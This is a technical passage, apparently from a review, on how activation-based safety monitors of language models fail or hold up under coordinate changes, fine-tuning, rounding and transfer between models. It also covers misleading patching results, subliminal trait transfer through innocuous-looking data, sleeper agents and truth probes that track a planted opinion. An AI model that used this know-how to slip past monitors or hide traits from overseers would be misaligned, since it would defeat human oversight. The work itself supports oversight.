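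A sparse probe, which uses only a few terms, fails when the coordinates change. Rotating the axes by 45° turns the single term $xy$ into $(u^2 - v^2)/2$, which has two terms. With 64 entries there are 2,145 possible terms up to degree 2, and a general change of coordinates spreads each product over many of them. Lee and Kondor fitted one probe with all the terms and another with the 50 most useful, then applied random affine maps. The full probe, with its coefficients rewritten, reproduced its scores to within about $10^{-11}$. The sparse probe, which had to keep its original 50 terms, fell to an $R^2$ of −18.3, where always guessing the average would score 0.

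Sparse probes can still be valid for a single model whose coordinates stay fixed. Small neural networks can be valid probes even when the coordinates change by an affine map, because a probe with ten ReLU units can absorb any such map into its incoming weights and still have ten units. The theorem excludes this family only because adding two such probes can require twenty units. So it gives a good reason to distrust sparse probes when coordinates may change, but a much weaker reason to reject small nonlinear probes.

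### Matching only what the probes read

A monitor requires two models to match only in what it reads. Lee and Kondor therefore define the *probe-visible quotient* of a set of linear probes, which treats two representations as the same if every probe gives them the same score. With the probes (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), for example, (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −7) count as the same because both probes give the third entry zero weight. If the probes on two models can produce the same scores for every input, the two quotients match exactly, even when the representations have different sizes.

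To try this on real models, they trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B. They then ran Qwen and a target model on about 21,000 texts and fitted a linear map from the target's activations to Qwen's quotient, which required no labels for the target. The table shows the AUROC for their five main properties.

| Property | Qwen, where the probe was trained | Mistral-7B | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
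| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking (attempts to get around safeguards) | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Content for moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Scores on Mistral ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 across properties, so success on one property is weak evidence of success on another. The choice of layer also matters. Averaged over the five properties, probes from layer 7 of Qwen scored about 0.6 on Mistral, while probes from layer 28 scored above 0.9. The map was fitted on texts from the training portions of the same datasets as the properties, so an overseer with less suitable texts should expect worse results.

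Lee and Kondor also compared the quotient with *full-state alignment*, which maps the whole representation. They built a set of eight probes without one for privacy violations. Only about 1.4% of the privacy probe's direction lay within the directions that the eight probes read. Full-state alignment still transferred the privacy probe to Mistral with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with only 0.68 for the quotient.

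They consider the lower score an advantage because it exposes a gap in what the eight probes cover. Their *silent-failure rate* is the share of tested properties that lie almost entirely outside the probes' directions but that full-state alignment still transfers to all three target models with an AUROC of at least 0.75. The rate was 0.238 (5 of 21 properties) with 11 probes and 0.381 (8 of 21) with five.

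The name is misleading, because none of these monitors failed. The privacy monitor worked well at 0.93, and the quotient made it worse. But there was no reason to trust the monitor before someone had checked it against labels. An overseer who has labelled examples for the new model should test the full-state version and use it if it passes. The quotient is more useful without labels, as a warning that the existing probes give no grounds for trusting a transferred monitor. On properties that the 11 probes did cover, using the quotient lowered AUROC by about one to three percentage points.

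### Fine-tuning and new versions

A monitor is more often applied to a retrained version of the same model than to a model from another developer. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the successors *distilled* from a stronger reasoning model (trained to imitate its outputs), the rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the separation between the two classes, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores, so the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

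AUROC can stay the same even when a monitor raises more false alarms. For example, adding 5 to every score preserves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, but may push every input over the alarm threshold. On harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, Tsatsos's probes raised false alarms 29% to 42% of the time on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found more damage. It tested frozen probes for four properties on two models after twelve kinds of update. Rounding the weights lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning caused drops that large in 43% to 54% of cases, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. The damage also varied by property. Across all updates, privacy probes suffered such drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes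 that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resembled them. The latter probes used the same set of prompts as Tsatsos's main test, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

The updated models usually still contained the information the probes had detected. Duan ran the old and updated models on the same unlabelled prompts, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though the standard was lenient: a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70. But the privacy probes, which had degraded most, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, about the same as their original 0.855.

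In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) transfer probes between models without fitting a map. They describe each input by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed example inputs, and train the probe on these angles, which do not change when a model's activations are rotated. An ordinary probe moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, although the two models' activation vectors have the same number of dimensions, while a probe trained on angles transferred well. Averaged within each kind of task, the transferred angle probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC they had on their original models.

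Some transfers still failed completely. A transferred probe for predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.79. GPT-OSS contained the information, but not in the arrangement the transferred probe needed. Tsatsos mentions a similar limit for sleeper agents. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that directions for detecting them worked across agents built from the same base model, but not across base models.

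### Steering vectors and dictionaries

Researchers also change a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations, which is called *steering*. A steering vector changes in the same way as a probe under a rotation, but not under other maps. For example, the earlier map from $(x, y)$ to $(x+y, y)$ turns $h = (2, 1)$ into (3, 1). The probe (1, −1) has to become (1, −2) to keep its score of 1. A steering vector of (1, −1) has to become (0, −1) so that both versions of the model end up in the same state, which is (3, 0) in both coordinate systems. Using the same converted vector to read and to steer will therefore give a wrong result for at least one of them.

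A constant shift between the two models doesn't affect steering, because it cancels:

$$[G(h + \delta) + b] - [Gh + b] = G\delta$$

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) drops the shift $b$ for this reason. The formula in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) adds it, which would turn a steering vector of zero into $b$.

Transfer often works in practice. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter model, where they usually had similar effects. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes between two sizes of Pythia. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those about programming code and human languages. Retraining the probes on the same features restored their performance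 there.

Sparse autoencoder dictionaries can also go out of date, and the usual measures may not show it. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared dictionaries trained on a base Gemma model with versions of those dictionaries trained further on chat data. Both sets preserved the chat model's predictions about equally well overall. But the base dictionaries reconstructed the direction associated with refusing requests with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the chat versions, so the overall measure would have understated the loss for an overseer interested in refusals.

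Retraining the dictionary may not fully solve this. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) found that retraining an old dictionary removed most of the reconstruction error in models trained over several generations on their own outputs. In the Pythia models, however, probes that used only the retrained dictionary's few best features still performed worse than before, though probes that used all its features did not.

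Comparing two models through a shared dictionary can produce the opposite mistake. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), the penalty that keeps the features sparse can make a concept that both models represent appear to exist only in the chat model. An overseer might then investigate that concept as if it were new.

### Rounding depends on the coordinates

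The shifted readout of Phi-4-mini showed that rounding can make two otherwise equivalent versions of a network behave differently, even without a monitor. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) takes advantage of this by rotating a model's residual stream to reduce *outliers*, the few activation entries that are much larger than the rest and make rounding to four bits inaccurate.

A simple 4-bit format divides a vector by a scale that makes its largest entry 7, rounds each entry to a whole number, and multiplies by the scale again. This turns (7, 0.4) into (7, 0), an error of 0.4. Rotating the vector by 45° first gives about (4.67, 5.23) and reduces the error to about 0.18. On a standard text, Llama-2-7B had a *perplexity* of 5.47 before rounding (lower means better predictions). This rose to 6.10 with QuaRot's 4-bit version, which rotates the model, and to 83.12 with SmoothQuant,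 an older method that doesn't.

A rotation can also increase rounding error. The vector (7, 6) fits the 4-bit format exactly, but rotating it by 45° gives about (0.71, 9.19), with a rounding error of 0.61. *RoSTE* (2025) found that rotation sometimes created new outliers in Pythia. *SpinQuant* (2024) rounded 100 versions of Llama-2-7B to four bits, each with a different random rotation. All 100 computed the same function before rounding, but afterwards the best version's average accuracy was 13 percentage points above the worst's.

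Duan's finding that rounding rarely harms probes does not extend to models rotated in this way, because none of the rounding methods in that study rotates the residual stream. A probe trained on the original model would be applied to rotated activations, as in the example where the score fell from 1 to −3. Someone who knows the rotation can easily fix this, but a developer who considers the rotation a detail of compression may not mention it.

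### Training can separate equal functions

Training is another process that can respond to differences with no effect on the output. Take the earlier two-weight model whose output is $abx$, with a correct product of 6. The weights (1, 2) and (0.1, 20) both give a product of 2, so the two models behave identically. For the input $x = 1$ and the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 6)^2$, the gradients are

$$(1, 2): \; (-8, -4) \qquad\qquad (0.1, 20): \; (-80, -0.4)$$

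Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a multiple of 0.01, one step takes (1, 2) to (1.08, 2.04), whose product is about 2.2, and takes (0.1, 20) to (0.9, 20.004), whose product is about 18. After the same training on the same data, two models that no behavioural test could distinguish now give very different outputs.

*Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) gives the general rule. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of a symmetry's change to the weights, the symmetry multiplies the gradient by $(J^{-1})^\top$. Here, making $a$ ten times smaller makes its gradient ten times larger. A rotation leaves the gradient's length unchanged, and plain gradient descent then keeps the rotated and original models equivalent at every step. Adam generally doesn't keep them equivalent, because its steps depend on the choice of axes.

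Some researchers use this to speed up training. *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) describes *teleportation*, which moves the weights to where the gradient is as large as possible without raising the error, then resumes training. This speeds up at least the next step if the steps are small enough. In the example the step was too large, so the product overshot 6.

Training data can also have effects that are hard to see in the data itself. In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model with the same starting point through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher to love something, such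 as pandas, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the lists.

The effect could be large. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary lists, and in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher told to love Trump. Yet when van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, it scored only 0.53, close to chance. Someone inspecting the lists could easily have concluded the two sets were equivalent.

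Subliminal learning can pass on a trait, but unreliably. The effect was weaker in Gemma, almost absent in Ministral, and reversed for a few animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it disappears when training updates all the weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

It isn't clear whether the student needs the teacher's exact starting weights or only the same starting function. One could test this by training two students on the same lists, one starting from the original model and the other from a rescaled copy. A copy with reordered units would not be a useful comparison, because the order of the units doesn't affect how gradient descent trains them.

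### Checks after a change of model

Duan recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning, and spot-checking them after rounding. The evidence above suggests a fuller procedure:

1. Ask the developer what changed, including any rotation or rescaling of the weights. If there was one, make the matching change to every probe, steering vector and dictionary. Before any rounding of the model, the old and new probe scores should agree almost exactly on the same inputs.
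2. Test the monitor on labelled examples, using the model in the number format in which it will run.
3. Measure how many cases the monitor catches at its actual alarm threshold, as well as its AUROC. For Duan's probes for high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive cases caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% fell by 0.117. Reset the threshold if necessary.
4. If the monitor has got worse, train a new probe on the new model for comparison. If the new probe works, the information is still there, and a map fitted to unlabelled pairs may repair the old one. If it doesn't, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that a linear probe can't read.
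5. Compare the monitor with a classifier that reads only the text. On prompts from a different source, one of Tsatsos's probes had an AUROC only 0.03 higher than such a classifier. A monitor that mostly detects alarming words may survive every update without telling the overseer much about the model's internal state.
6. Repeat the tests after further training, even if the new model started out with exactly the same outputs as one that passed.

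## Testing whether an apparently idle difference is idle

In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm proposed an experiment on a difference that physicists had considered idle. The set-up resembles the split electron beam discussed earlier, but the two halves pass on opposite sides of a long coil of wire before they meet at the screen. A current in the coil produces a magnetic field inside it but none outside. A shield keeps the electrons out of the coil, so they pass only through places where the magnetic field is zero. Yet turning on the current shifts the interference pattern, as later experiments confirmed.

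In classical physics, the force on a charge depends only on the fields at its location. The current does change the potential outside the coil, but with no field there, this seemed to make no physical difference. The quantum equation for an electron, however, contains the potential instead of the fields. *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* derives the consequence. Each half of the beam gains a phase proportional to the potential added up along its path, and the pattern depends on the difference between the two phases:

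$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{q}{\hbar}\oint \mathbf{A}\cdot d\mathbf{r} = \frac{q\,\Phi}{\hbar}$$

Here $\mathbf{A}$ is the magnetic part of the four-potential, $q$ is the electron's charge and $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. The circle on the integral sign means the integral runs around the closed loop formed by the two paths. $\Phi$ is the magnetic flux, which is the strength of the field inside the coil times the coil's cross-sectional area. In the usual gauge, $\mathbf{A}$ circles the coil with strength $\Phi/2\pi r$ at distance $r$. A circle at that distance has length $2\pi r$, so the loop integral is $\Phi$ at any distance.

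A gauge transformation changes both phases by the same amount, because the two paths start and end at the same points. For example, it might turn phases of 90° and −90° into 130° and −50°. The difference is still 180°, which turns a bright point on the screen dark. So the loop integral is also an invariant, and potentials related by a gauge transformation are still redundant descriptions that give the same predictions. The mistake was to assume that the field values at the points the electrons visit were the only invariants. *The Aharonov-Bohm effect* (Gomes, 2025) shows that if a region has a hole in it, as the space around the coil does, two potentials can have the same field throughout the region without being related by any gauge transformation.

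Physicists agree about the prediction but not about what acts on the electrons. Aharonov and Bohm first took the effect to show that potentials have a fundamental role. *Gauge-underdetermination and shades of locality in the Aharonov-Bohm effect* (2021) objects that if potentials are real, the choice of gauge is no longer a convention, because each choice describes a different state of the world. According to an interview in *Theoretical Discovery, Experiment, and Controversy in the Aharonov-Bohm Effect* (2025), Aharonov now prefers to call the effect a non-local effect of the field. *Nonlocality of the Aharonov-Bohm Effect* (Aharonov, Cohen and Rohrlich, 2015) argues that one aspect of the effect is instantaneous and that no local, gauge-invariant variables can explain it.

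Gomes thinks the phase can be explained locally, by a rule for comparing neighbouring points. Similarly, a paper cone is flat everywhere except at its tip, but an arrow carried around the tip without being twisted comes back pointing in a new direction. Wallace's local account instead treats matter and the electromagnetic field as a single object, which requires quantum field theory.

By analogy, an overseer of a network should ask whether the list of quantities a difference leaves unchanged is complete before calling that difference idle. These physicists don't draw the analogy.

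### Directions the output seems to ignore

Adding a constant to all of a classifier's logits leaves the probabilities alone. But in 2020 Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed a way to flag inputs unlike the training data that depends on this constant. They used the *energy* of the logits:

$$E = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but the first set has an energy of −2.41 and the second −12.41. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on a classifier of small photographs, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted was 18 points lower than with a detector based on the highest probability. No single score solves this kind of detection still, and no method performed best on every dataset in the 2023 benchmark OpenOOD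 v1.5.

The softmax shift changes the energy, so the energy depends on which of many equivalent readouts a model happens to have. If an engineer recentres the readout so that each input's logits average zero, both sets of logits above become 1, 0 and −1, with an energy of −1.41, and the detector can no longer separate them. The classifier's predictions don't change, so testing the classifier would not reveal that the detector had stopped working.

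A language model's readout also barely responds to certain directions of the final representation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron that seems to write to such a direction. Training penalises large weights, so the researchers expected neurons with large weights to do something useful. In a GPT-2 Medium model, the neuron with the 15th-largest weights was in the last layer, where it could affect only the current prediction, but its direct effect on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's. Holding its activation at higher values made the model less confident but barely changed the rank of the correct next token. The researchers called it an *entropy neuron* because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities.

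The neuron affects the output through normalisation. For example, suppose the final vector is (2, 0, −2, 0) and the readout copies the first three entries as logits and ignores the fourth. RMSNorm first divides the vector by 1.41, so the logits are 1.41, 0 and −1.41, and the highest probability is 0.77. If a neuron adds 4 to the ignored entry, RMSNorm divides by 2.45 instead. The logits shrink to 0.82, 0 and −0.82, which lowers the highest probability to 0.61 but leaves the ranking unchanged.

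Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, confirmed this mechanism. GPT-2 Small's readout takes in 768 dimensions but barely responds to about a dozen of them, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those. The researchers replaced each tested neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding its scale fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers also found entropy neurons in several model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

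The size of the effect also depends on the text. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on sequences in which the same 100 tokens appeared twice. The model becomes very confident during the repeat, and one entropy neuron reduces this confidence. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by as much as 70%.

You can't tell from a neuron's own weights whether it is idle, because entropy neurons can become idle while keeping their large weights. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) gradually replaced the normalisation in GPT-2 models with a fixed scale, fine-tuning as they went. Holding any of the three main entropy neurons at its average value raised the error in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the altered model.

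Baroni and colleagues also measured the error a tester can introduce by ignoring normalisation. A common shortcut estimates each attention head's direct effect on the logits while keeping the normalisation scale fixed. These estimates were wrong by an average of 49% of the typical effect in the original GPT-2 Small, but exact in the version without normalisation.

### Interventions that wake a dormant direction

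Intervening can also make an idle direction look important. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on one input but replaces part of its internal state with the same part from a run on a second input. If the output changes to match the second input, that part seems to carry the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this inference can be wrong.

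Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose we now run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. This sets $h_1 + h_2$ to 5, its value in the other run, and leaves $h_1 - h_2$ at 1. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 4 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third unit. The patch moved the information from the unread unit into the dormant one.

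Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. The model correctly predicts "Mary" as the next word. To find a direction that encodes which name came first, they used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output. They then measured what percentage of the logit gap between the two names each patch removed. A patch that scores above 100% reverses the model's preference on average, and one that scores below zero strengthens that preference.

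| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the chosen later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. In the feed-forward layer, patching the learned direction removes almost half the gap, but most of that effect disappears when the direction's unread part is taken out. Patching the whole layer doesn't reduce the gap at all. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which is strong evidence that a patch can succeed without revealing anything the model learned.

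Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the word "illusion". They point out that there is no reason to expect activations to avoid directions that later weights map to zero, so even a faithful direction may have a component that those weights map to zero. In the three-unit network, they apply the test to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing that component from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along the remaining direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejects the third unit.

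But their figure depends on using the remaining vector at its reduced length. The formula for patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, which gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues expected the longer vector to increase the discrepancy. Even with this correction, the test can't distinguish the third unit from the misleading direction in this network, because the readable part of the misleading direction points the same way as the remaining vector and also gives 5.

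There may be no real difference between the misleading direction and the faithful one. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the three hidden units can give the misleading direction the role of the faithful one, so the distinction depends on the coordinates. In GPT-2, however, the corresponding change would have to mix the feed-forward layer with the residual stream, which the architecture keeps separate.

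Wu and colleagues also object that the patch in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues consider the logit gap more informative, because several components often contribute to the same task and three patches of that size would change the answer. The two groups agree on the main empirical point, since both found that the residual stream after the same layer carries the position of the names and neither found much evidence of it in the feed-forward layer.

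Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer the more general check of comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. They prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole state moves the output by 1 and one direction moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state without representing the concept more cleanly.

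In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, patching a single direction in the final state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire state. The usual training objective for distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they trained the direction to match the whole-state effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. An overseer should therefore distrust a learned direction that has a larger effect than the whole state. If patching the whole state has no effect, the difference may still matter, because the effects of two parts may cancel on the tested inputs but not on others.

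### The same outputs from different mechanisms

Two whole networks can also agree on every tested output without any known symmetry connecting them. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues gave an example in 2025 with small networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but the networks responded differently to changes in their weights. In the bred network for a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth or make an eye wink. In the trained network, such changes tended to distort the picture without altering any recognisable feature.

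Reordering or rescaling hidden units can't explain this contrast, because the same changes to single weights would still be available, differing only in size. Untested inputs can't explain it either, since one can check every point in the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations "fractured" and "entangled". They suspect that large models have similar representations, which might make them worse at generalising and learning new things, but the results from the picture networks don't establish that.

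Many explanations may fit even a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could try every *circuit*, meaning every subset of units and connections that links inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's units as logic gates.

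They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could represent each algorithm's variables. They found 159 ways to assign units to variables for which swapping values between inputs had exactly the predicted effect, including some for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on interventions didn't identify one algorithm. As the network's width grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but didn't produce a unique explanation.

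The network still does something definite, since anyone can calculate its activations, but too many descriptions of it pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. It can matter to an overseer, because two explanations that fit every test so far may predict different behaviour after a further change. Also, if the network has several working circuits, damaging one may leave the behaviour intact.

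New data can reveal differences between trained language models too. In 2019, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. On ordinary test data, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence implies the other, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

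Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues later connected differences of this kind to the models' weights. They found that fine-tuned text classifiers formed clusters. Averaging the weights of models within a cluster reduced accuracy only slightly, while averaging across clusters raised the error. On specially designed test sets, one cluster behaved as if it ignored word order, and another relied on simple rules of syntax. The models all started from the same pretrained weights, so the error probably did not rise just because their units were ordered differently.

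### What a null result licenses

An overseer who suspects that a difference is idle can test this by intervening on it, tracing every path out of it, changing the data, or fine-tuning the model. Each of these tests can find no effect even when the difference matters.

To intervene, the overseer replaces the part of one description that differs with the corresponding part of the other and keeps everything else the same. If the output doesn't change, the difference has no effect on its own, at that size, on those inputs. It may still matter in combination with something else. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least one of two units is on. If both are on, switching off either one changes nothing, but switching off both changes the output to 0. A layer of 3,072 units has about 4.7 million pairs and far more groups of three or more, so nobody can try every combination. The overseer can also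 try changes larger than any that occur naturally. These may expose a dormant unit, but an effect found this way doesn't show that the difference matters in normal operation.

Following the paths means listing every component that reads the difference, including normalisation, attention from later positions, and any monitors. This can sometimes prove that a difference is idle. The weights after a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in that layer have no effect on the output. This holds for every input, but new weights could change it, and a probe attached to the layer might still respond to those directions. When Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8, however, they found no direction that all the later components ignore.

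Checking each path separately can miss a difference that matters. A suitable gauge makes the potential zero along either side of Aharonov and Bohm's coil, and the effect appears only where the two halves of the beam meet. By analogy, a tester should check where a network combines its branches, such as the sums in the residual stream and the normalisation that follows them.

Changing the data is the easiest test to quantify. If 10,000 randomly chosen inputs show no difference, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of that kind would. In a system that handles a million requests a day, that still allows up to about 300 differences a day. The estimate also assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs, and the sentence pairs that separated the BERT models did not. Random sampling would also probably miss a sleeper agent's trigger. The overseer should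 therefore include inputs chosen to provoke a difference, such as repeated text, unfamiliar subjects and swapped roles.

Fine-tuning can reveal a difference between two models that agree on all the available data, but it can also make equivalent models look different. Rescaled versions of one function can diverge after a single training step, as in the two-weight example. The overseer should first remove the known symmetries by balancing or aligning the weights, then train each model several times to see how much the results vary by chance. To study a particular change, the overseer also needs a control that gets the same training without that change. Baroni and colleagues used such a control and found that ordinary fine-tuning weakened GPT-2's entropy neurons even when the normalisation was left in place.

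If the models still agree after fine-tuning, that is evidence only about the dataset and training method used. Fine-tuning may also leave the original mechanism in place. In 2023 Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning could fail to stop image classifiers from relying on a misleading cue in their training data. The overseer should therefore repeat the interventions and the provoking inputs on the fine-tuned models.

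## Swaps that the available evidence cannot detect

An important difference can be undetectable from an overseer's evidence. This happens when the evidence is symmetric under a swap of two things the overseer needs to tell apart, such as true and false, or what an agent seeks and what it avoids. The tests just described can miss a difference because nobody tried the right input, but here both possibilities predict the same result for every input of the available kind, so trying more of them doesn't help.

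### True and false

An overseer may want to know whether a model internally represents a statement as true, whatever the model writes. Training a probe for this normally requires statements that people have labelled, and people don't know the answers to all the questions they would like to ask. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". They recorded the model's activations for both and subtracted each group's average, to remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. They then trained a linear probe to give each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and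 $p^-$ for the "No" version, by minimising the average over all questions of

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for every claim.

Suppose one probe gives a claim 0.9 and its negation 0.1. The first term of the loss is 0 and the second is $0.1^2$, so the loss is 0.01. A probe that gives the claim 0.1 and its negation 0.9 has the same loss but gives the opposite answer. Minimising the loss therefore separates claims from their negations but doesn't determine which group is true.

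Burns and colleagues acknowledge this. They scored each probe with its answers as given and with them reversed, then kept the higher accuracy. On this measure CCS averaged 71.2% across five language models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The measure overstates the accuracy of weak probes, because no probe can score below 50% on it. Still, resolving the swap takes few labels. If a probe is right 71.2% of the time, testing it on 25 labelled questions would show whether to reverse its answers about 99% of the time.

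They also suggest a way to tell which group is the true one without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "cats are birds" in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the group that statement falls into is the false one. This works because exchanging true and false everywhere would turn the rule for "and" into the rule for "or", and we know which word is which. The method requires a model that represents the truth of compound statements and a probe that can read that representation.

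### Features that pass for truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that one can reverse a probe's answers on any subset of the questions without changing a slightly corrected version of the loss, which treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. For ten questions, this means all 1,024 patterns of yes and no have the same loss. By analogy with physics, reversing every answer is like a global symmetry, and reversing them question by question is like a local one. A few labels are enough to resolve the global symmetry but not the local one.

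The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can produce every pattern, or that training would find the wrong one, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word perfectly.

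In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from someone called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she always answered wrongly about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her answers about companies and the correct answers on other topics. The other two unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct answers. With a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the probes predicted it.

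These results show that the methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes the truth. They don't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs as beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. But they expect the problem to persist in methods that come after CCS, because representing what various people believe helps a model predict human text, and those beliefs, like the truth, are roughly consistent. The test with "and" wouldn't distinguish Alice's beliefs from the truth, since Alice presumably also rejects the claim that cats are both mammals and birds.

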